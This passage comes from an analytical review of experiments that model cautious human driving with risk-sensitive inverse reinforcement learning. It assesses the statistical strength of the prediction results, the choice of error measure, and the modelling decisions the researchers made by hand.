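If the effect is real, it violates translation invariance, which coherent risk measures require, as in the earlier example of the full and empty wallets. In the joystick game, a participant who thought their score was high might have started to play safe, but the modelled driver's choices do not depend on the score. Majumdar and colleagues did not report whether participants' gaps changed as their scores grew.

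The same 15 people also answered questions about simple lotteries, so this is one of the few studies to compare attitudes to risk across two tasks. For each of eight amounts from €10 to €2,000, they stated what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good as having that amount for certain. Someone who wants a 40 per cent chance before giving up €1,000 is risk-averse, because a 20 per cent chance is already worth €1,000 on average. Lazzati and Metelli used the answers to work out each person's utility curve and compared it with that person's choices in the money game.

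They scored each curve by the share of the best possible average utility that the person's plan gave up, so a lower score means a better fit. People's own lottery curves averaged 22 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a straight line and 13 per cent for a square-root curve shared by everyone. They write that the shared curve beat every participant's own, but in the individual results it did so for only 12 of the 15. Assuming that everyone is moderately cautious therefore appears to have been more useful than knowing how each person handles lotteries.

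However, the score favours curves that flatten out. Suppose a plan is certain to earn 75 per cent of the best plan's money. It falls short of the best plan by 25 per cent on a straight line, 13 per cent on a square-root curve and 44 per cent on a squared curve, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Two participants scored 25, 11 and 44 per cent on these curves, almost exactly this pattern. The low average for the square-root curve is therefore weak evidence that people were cautious, and the comparison with their lottery answers is hard to interpret. A more informative test would have been to check whether the people who were most cautious about lotteries were also the most cautious in the game.

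Two other participants gave the clearest result. Their choices fitted all four curves to within 1 per cent, so their plans would have suited a cautious, risk-neutral or risk-seeking person equally well. Lazzati and Metelli cited them as real examples of behaviour from which the utility cannot be determined.

### Checks that the driving studies left out

If an envelope measures a lasting trait, fitting it twice to the same person should give similar results. None of the driving papers reports doing this. Predicting a second minute of driving is a related but less demanding test, because a preference for 25-metre gaps would also carry over from one minute to the next. The published recordings from the 2018 experiment could be used for a rough retest, by fitting a new envelope to each person's held-out minute and checking whether it resembles that person's first envelope more than it resembles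 other people's. A retest on another day would be more convincing, but participants would need plenty of practice first, since people change their driving style as they get used to a simulator.

A harder test is whether the fitted attitude to risk predicts behaviour in a different situation. Suppose a driver knows the odds and follows conditional value-at-risk at level 0.5, which means treating any manoeuvre by the leader as at most twice as likely as it is. This driver would plan for a deceleration probability of up to 0.6 if the leader decelerates on 30 per cent of draws, and up to 0.2 if it does so on 10 per cent. Researchers could fit the level in one drive and use it to predict behaviour in the other. Majumdar and colleagues also planned to study drone pilots in cluttered spaces, and recruiting the same people for both tasks would show whether those who drive cautiously also fly cautiously.

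An independent measure of attitude would also help, if it did not have the same weakness. The best-known behavioural candidate is the balloon task, in which each pump adds money to a balloon that may burst and wipe out everything earned on it. Scores correlate with self-reported drinking, drug use and gambling. Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the task to 23 university students in Beijing. Each balloon was equally likely to burst on any pump from 1 to 128, so stopping after about 64 pumps would have earned the most on average, but the students averaged 29.

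Liu and colleagues interpreted this as general risk aversion. But they had not told the students how the balloons worked, and a risk-neutral student who thought that every balloon would burst by pump 58 would also stop after 29. Like the driving task, the balloon task therefore cannot separate beliefs about the odds from attitude to risk. Liu and colleagues also judged 30 balloons per student too few to fit a model to each one, so they compared a bolder half of the group with a more cautious half. To check the driving envelopes, researchers would do better to use lotteries with stated odds, or a balloon task that explains the odds first. They could not rely on a questionnaire, because the answers of Suresh and colleagues' 82 participants were essentially unrelated to the routes they chose.

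Experimenters could also measure beliefs during the drive by selling tickets on the leader's next manoeuvre. One ticket pays €100 if the leader decelerates, and another pays €100 if it does not. A driver with a firm belief of 0.7 that the leader will decelerate would pay up to €70 for the first and €30 for the second, a total of €100. A driver with participant 2's range of 0.5 to 0.85 would pay up to €50 and €15, which is €35 short of €100 and matches the width of the range. If participant 2 instead offered €30 and €70, they would know the odds, and something other than their beliefs about the leader would have to explain the long gap.

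## How strong the evidence for better prediction is

A model can predict people well even if its envelope does not separate caution from mistaken beliefs. Majumdar et al. and Singh et al. both concluded that the coherent-risk model captured people's driving more accurately than the risk-neutral model. They reported results for each of the ten participants, but no averages or significance tests. The averages, tests and correlations given here are calculated from their published tables.

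### Averages and sign tests

In the joystick game, the average error in following distance was 5.85 for the coherent-risk model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral model, a difference of 2 per cent. Averaging the participants' percentage changes instead makes the coherent-risk model 1.5 per cent worse. Both results are weak because of participant 9, without whom the average errors are 5.21 and 6.00, a 13 per cent advantage for the coherent-risk model.

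Leaving out Participant 9, the one participant who spoils the result, is hard to justify. A fairer approach would be to fall back on the risk-neutral model whenever a participant's envelope covers almost the whole simplex, as Participant 9's did. The researchers could have seen this before they made any predictions. Under that rule, the average error would have been 5.25, or 12 per cent below the risk-neutral model's. But they did not set the rule in advance, so testing it would require a new experiment.

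The coherent-risk model predicted better than the other model for eight of the ten participants. A sign test counts these wins and ignores their size. If the models were equally good, each participant would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible outcomes, of which 56 have at least eight heads and another 56 have at least eight tails. The p-value is therefore 112/1,024, or about 0.11, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

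Two of the eight wins, for participants 6 and 7, were by only 0.1. Treating them as draws leaves six wins among the other eight participants and a p-value of about 0.29. A signed-rank test, which also ranks the differences by size, gives a p-value of about 0.19 for all ten participants. The joystick results are encouraging, but on their own they don't show that the coherent-risk model predicts better.

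The 2018 results are much stronger. The coherent-risk model predicted forward distance better for all ten participants (p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002). The average improvement was 10.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 15 per cent. The scoring may understate the gain, because a doubled error lowers the score more than a halved error raises it.

However, the ten participants' results are not fully independent, because they all faced the same sequence of manoeuvres. If that sequence happened to suit the coherent-risk model, it favoured the model for every participant. The p-value is therefore good evidence about what would happen with ten more people behind the same leader, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the leader made its moves in a different order.

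The 2018 table also gives only percentages, so the average improvement in metres is unknown. Neither group compared the models with a simple rule, such as assuming the follower will keep its current acceleration. If such a rule predicted the follower's position better than both driving models, a 10.6 per cent difference between them would matter little for a robot. In the study of people bracing against a robot's push, a simpler model, ordinary logistic regression, fitted the choices about as well as prospect theory did.

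### Fifty-one segments of one drive

Ten participants with 51 segments each make 510 comparisons. These provide less evidence than 510 independent comparisons would, because each segment of a drive begins where the last one ended, with the same gap and the same speeds. Participant 2 spent most of the drive five or six car lengths back, so many of this person's segments record nearly the same situation.

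All 51 predictions also depend on one set of weights and one envelope. If the minute used for fitting produced an envelope that exaggerates braking, every later prediction for that participant will tend to exaggerate it too.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that the results of neighbouring segments have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, which fades by the same factor with each further step. (The 0.8 is invented.) For estimating the average over a long drive, $n$ such segments are worth about

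$$n_{\text{effective}} \approx n \, \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With 51 segments, that is about 6. The true correlation could be much lower, and anyone with the data could estimate it.

Even thousands of independent segments from participant 2 would be evidence about participant 2 only. The strength of the evidence about drivers in general depends mainly on the number of participants, which was ten.

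### Better predictions where there was little danger

The coherent-risk model improved predictions of sideways distance by 11.0 per cent on average, slightly more than for forward distance. Yet Singh and colleagues say the main source of risk was the leader's acceleration and braking, which implies that the model should help mainly with forward distance. Sideways predictions improved for nine of the ten participants (sign-test p-value of about 0.02). For Participant 4, whom the researchers classed as risk neutral, the improvement was 12.0 per cent sideways and only 2.6 per cent forward.

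Singh and colleagues called the two models' sideways predictions comparable, since the errors were only 0.19 to 0.42 metres in lanes 3 metres wide. Cutting the largest of these errors by 11 per cent removes less than 5 centimetres, so the gain has little practical value. Chance can produce large percentage changes in errors this small, but it should make predictions worse about as often as better, and they were worse for only one participant.

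The limited set of movements may explain part of the pattern. Each of the 15 sequences fixes both the pedals and the steering, so a model that predicts the right braking also predicts the steering paired with it. If this were the whole explanation, participants with large gains in forward prediction should also have large gains in sideways prediction. The correlation between the two gains is 0.57, or 0.37 without participant 2. With so few participants, these estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out that explanation.

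The coherent-risk model's extra flexibility could also improve its predictions for reasons unrelated to danger. Two of its eight bounds concern lane changes, so it can represent a participant who expects more or fewer of them than the true 10 per cent. The two models also have separate weights for the sideways features, but these probably don't explain the largest gain, participant 2's 22.2 per cent. A participant's six weights add up to 1, and participant 2's four published forward weights leave 0.056 for the two sideways features in each model, so the sideways weights could differ only in how they split this small amount.

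The sideways result makes it harder to credit the whole 10.6 per cent to caution about braking, because whatever improved the sideways predictions may have improved the forward ones too. Subtracting one percentage from the other would not show that caution contributed nothing, however, since better forward predictions could have produced some of the sideways gain.

The joystick experiment had no such gain, with average sideways errors of 2.81 for the coherent-risk model and 2.77 for the risk-neutral one. In that experiment, the two models shared their weights, and the participant controlled forward and sideways speed separately. Each model also made a single prediction, whereas the 2018 models spread their probability over a menu, and this difference affects the error measure.

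### Confidence and the error measure

The 2018 error is an average over all 15 sequences, weighted by the model's probabilities. A model can therefore lower its error by becoming more confident, even if its best guess stays the same. For example, if there were only two candidate paths, one with an error of 1 and the other with an error of 3, a model that already favored the first path would lower its average error by giving that path more probability.

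| Model | Probability of the path with error 1 | Probability of the path with error 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Both models pick the same path as the most likely, but the confident one has a score that is a third lower.

A confident model scores worse than a hesitant one when its best guess is wrong. If both models had favoured the path with an error of 3, the confident one would have scored 2.8 and the hesitant one 2.2. But this penalty is too small to discourage overconfidence. Suppose a driver takes path A 60 per cent of the time and path B 40 per cent, and mistaking one for the other is an error of 2. A model that gives exactly those probabilities scores 0.96 on average. A model that is always certain of path A scores 0.80, which is 17 per cent better, although it describes the driver less accurately.

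A better score would use the probability that the model assigned to what the driver did. The researchers maximised the logarithm of this probability when they fitted the models, so they could also have reported it for the held-out minute. On a logarithmic scale, a model that is certain of path A gets an infinite penalty the first time the driver takes path B.

How concentrated the models' predicted probabilities are depends partly on $\beta$, the number that controls how consistently the modelled driver picks low-cost sequences. Singh and colleagues did not report its value, how they chose it, or whether they used the same value for both models.

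Even a shared value of $\beta$ would not make the two models' predictions equally confident. In the earlier simulator example, where the driver could stay close or hang back, both models had the same $\beta$, yet the coherent-risk model gave hanging back a probability close to 1, while the risk-neutral model gave the two options nearly equal probabilities. Planning for the worst case created a large difference between the options, whereas averaging over the manoeuvres nearly cancelled it.

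The fitting method may have widened this gap. Because the weights must add up to 1, the risk-neutral model cannot scale up all its costs to make more confident predictions. It can only shift weight towards features that vary more between sequences. The coherent-risk model can do that and can also move the bounds of its envelope to increase the differences between sequences. If participants drove more consistently than the chosen $\beta$ implied, fitting could have moved the envelope even for someone with no special caution, so the fitted envelope might partly reflect how consistently a person drives.

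Confidence cannot explain the whole gap between the two models' scores. When participant 2 braked within four car lengths of the leader, the risk-neutral model's most likely sequence was wrong, and a higher $\beta$ would have made its score worse. But Singh and colleagues published the most likely sequences for only a few moments, so it is unclear how often the models predicted different actions rather than the same action with different confidence. Scoring only each model's most likely sequence would answer this, as would fitting $\beta$ separately for each model before comparing them.

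Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave explicit advice on a similar setting. Their method identifies a person's attitude to risk from a series of choices between two options, and allows for careless answers. Whenever two candidate attitudes predict different answers, the person's choice multiplies the odds in favour of the successful candidate by $e^{\kappa}$. They warned that too high a $\kappa$ leads to overconfident conclusions and too low a $\kappa$ makes learning slow, and they recommended matching it to how reliably people choose what they prefer. For someone who does so at least 55 per cent of the time,

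$$\kappa = \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2,$$

so each answer changes the odds by a factor of about 1.2. At 90 per cent, the factor is 9. A similar estimate of how consistent each participant was would have given the driving experiments a defensible value of $\beta$.

### Choices made by hand

Both groups made many modelling decisions themselves instead of learning them from the data.

| Choice | Joystick game | 2018 simulator |
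|---|---|---|
| Features in the driving cost | 4 | 6 |
| Constants for the distance penalties | 10 for both | 1 for too close, 0.05 for too far |
| Start of the prepare phase | 0.3 s before the draw | 0.7 s before the draw |
| Draws covered by each plan | 1 | 2 |
| Movements available to the modelled driver | Any within the joystick's limits | 15 sequences, then 5 |
| Directions of the envelope's sides | Set by the cuts | 8, fixed in advance |

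These decisions were often reasonable. For example, Singh and colleagues chose the constants to keep the costs numerically well behaved over the usual range of positions and speeds. They set the prepare phase to roughly match what participants did during the minute used for fitting, but they used one value for everybody, although people presumably differ in how early they prepare.

In 2019, Chen and colleagues used similar features for a similar task, but their constants for being too far away and for travelling at a different speed were both ten times as large. Neither the 2017 nor the 2018 paper reports whether different choices would have changed the comparison between the models, except for the choice of planning horizon.

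A poor choice of features can hurt the risk-neutral model more than the risk-sensitive one, even though both use the same features, because the risk-sensitive model's envelope may make up for a missing feature. The clearest example is a preferred following distance.

Singh and colleagues also cited performance on the held-out minute as support for their choice of features. If they had tried several sets of features and kept the one that worked best on that minute, it would no longer have been fully held out. Their paper does not describe any such search.

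### What the held-out driving tested

In both experiments, the held-out minute came from the same session as the minute used for fitting. The person, the task, the simulated car and the manoeuvre probabilities stayed the same.

This is a fair test of overfitting, but it is easy in other respects. A model will predict better if it has learned any habit that lasts a few minutes, whether that is caution, a preference for long gaps or a way of using the pedals.

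Each prediction also covered only 1.5 seconds, or 2 seconds in the joystick game. The models started every segment from the cars' real positions, so errors could not build up from one segment to the next. An autonomous car planning to merge would benefit from predictions of where the follower will be several seconds later. Small errors in predicted speed could grow into large errors in the predicted gap by then, and the published results don't show which model would be more accurate over that longer period.

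The held-out driving from both experiments totals less than 23 minutes. Nobody drove for long enough to become tired or bored, or to learn the leader's habits thoroughly. A collision meant only a bad moment in a game. People might be far more cautious if a crash could injure them, which could make the coherent-risk model more useful than it was in the simulator. But real danger could also make everyone equally cautious, in which case learning each person's envelope would help less.

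Both experiments tested the models only on people whose driving the researchers had already recorded. An autonomous car usually encounters a driver for a few seconds, too briefly to collect the minute of data needed to fit the model, so it would have to start from something like an average envelope. Researchers could test this approach by fitting the model to nine participants and predicting the tenth. The result would still be weak evidence about drivers in general, since the papers do not give the participants' ages or driving experience.

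The road and traffic were also simple, with only one other car, which did not react to the participant. On a real road, the driver in front may speed up to escape a tailgater or brake to annoy one, and the driver behind may anticipate this. Singh and colleagues listed such interactions as future work, along with tests on an autonomous car.

### Reanalysis and newer methods

Although Singh and colleagues released the data and code from their 2018 experiment, as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a reanalysis or an independent replication of either comparison. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest, but they did not test predictions of people's driving on held-out data.

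Reanalyzing the existing data could strengthen the evidence. Researchers could fit the models to the later minute and predict the earlier one. They could also predict each participant's behavior using the other nine participants' envelopes. If the improvement comes from individual attitudes to risk, a person's own envelope should predict best. If another participant's envelope worked about as well, the improvement would come more from the model's general form or the confidence of its predictions.

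Later research on learning from cautious decision-makers has mostly used other kinds of data. *Risk Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by a team that included two of the 2018 researchers, describes algorithms that learn a task from an expert's recorded behaviour. The team tested them on four simulated control tasks.

In 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed a method that learns a distribution of possible rewards for each action, where most methods learn a single number. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that give the expert an average total at least as high as the learner's. Their method compares the full distributions of those totals. It adjusts the rewards so that, as far as possible, the expert is at least as likely as the learner to reach any given total. It can therefore detect differences in spread even when the averages are the same.

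The first test used a five-by-five grid with a reliable goal and an unpredictable one. A simulated cautious agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs, and the method recovered both the average rewards and the greater variability of the unpredictable goal.

The experiments also used simulated robots that had learned from the start to avoid bad outcomes. A running robot called HalfCheetah, for instance, had a 10 per cent chance of losing 70 points whenever it exceeded a speed limit. From ten recorded runs, the method produced a robot that scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the original and 2,828 for a robot that copied the recorded actions.

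The only living decision-makers were mice. Wu and colleagues analysed 159 sequences of mouse behaviour, such as sniffing and grooming, and compared the inferred rewards with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. They found a correlation of about 0.3 between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine signal. This checks the method against something outside the model, which the driving experiments did not do. But the mice were exploring freely with no explicit rewards, so the result does not test how well the method captures caution about danger.

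Researchers must also choose a risk measure beforehand, such as conditional value-at-risk at a particular level. The method then learns the rewards and a policy suited to that measure. Even if it predicted drivers very well, it would not by itself show how cautious each one was.
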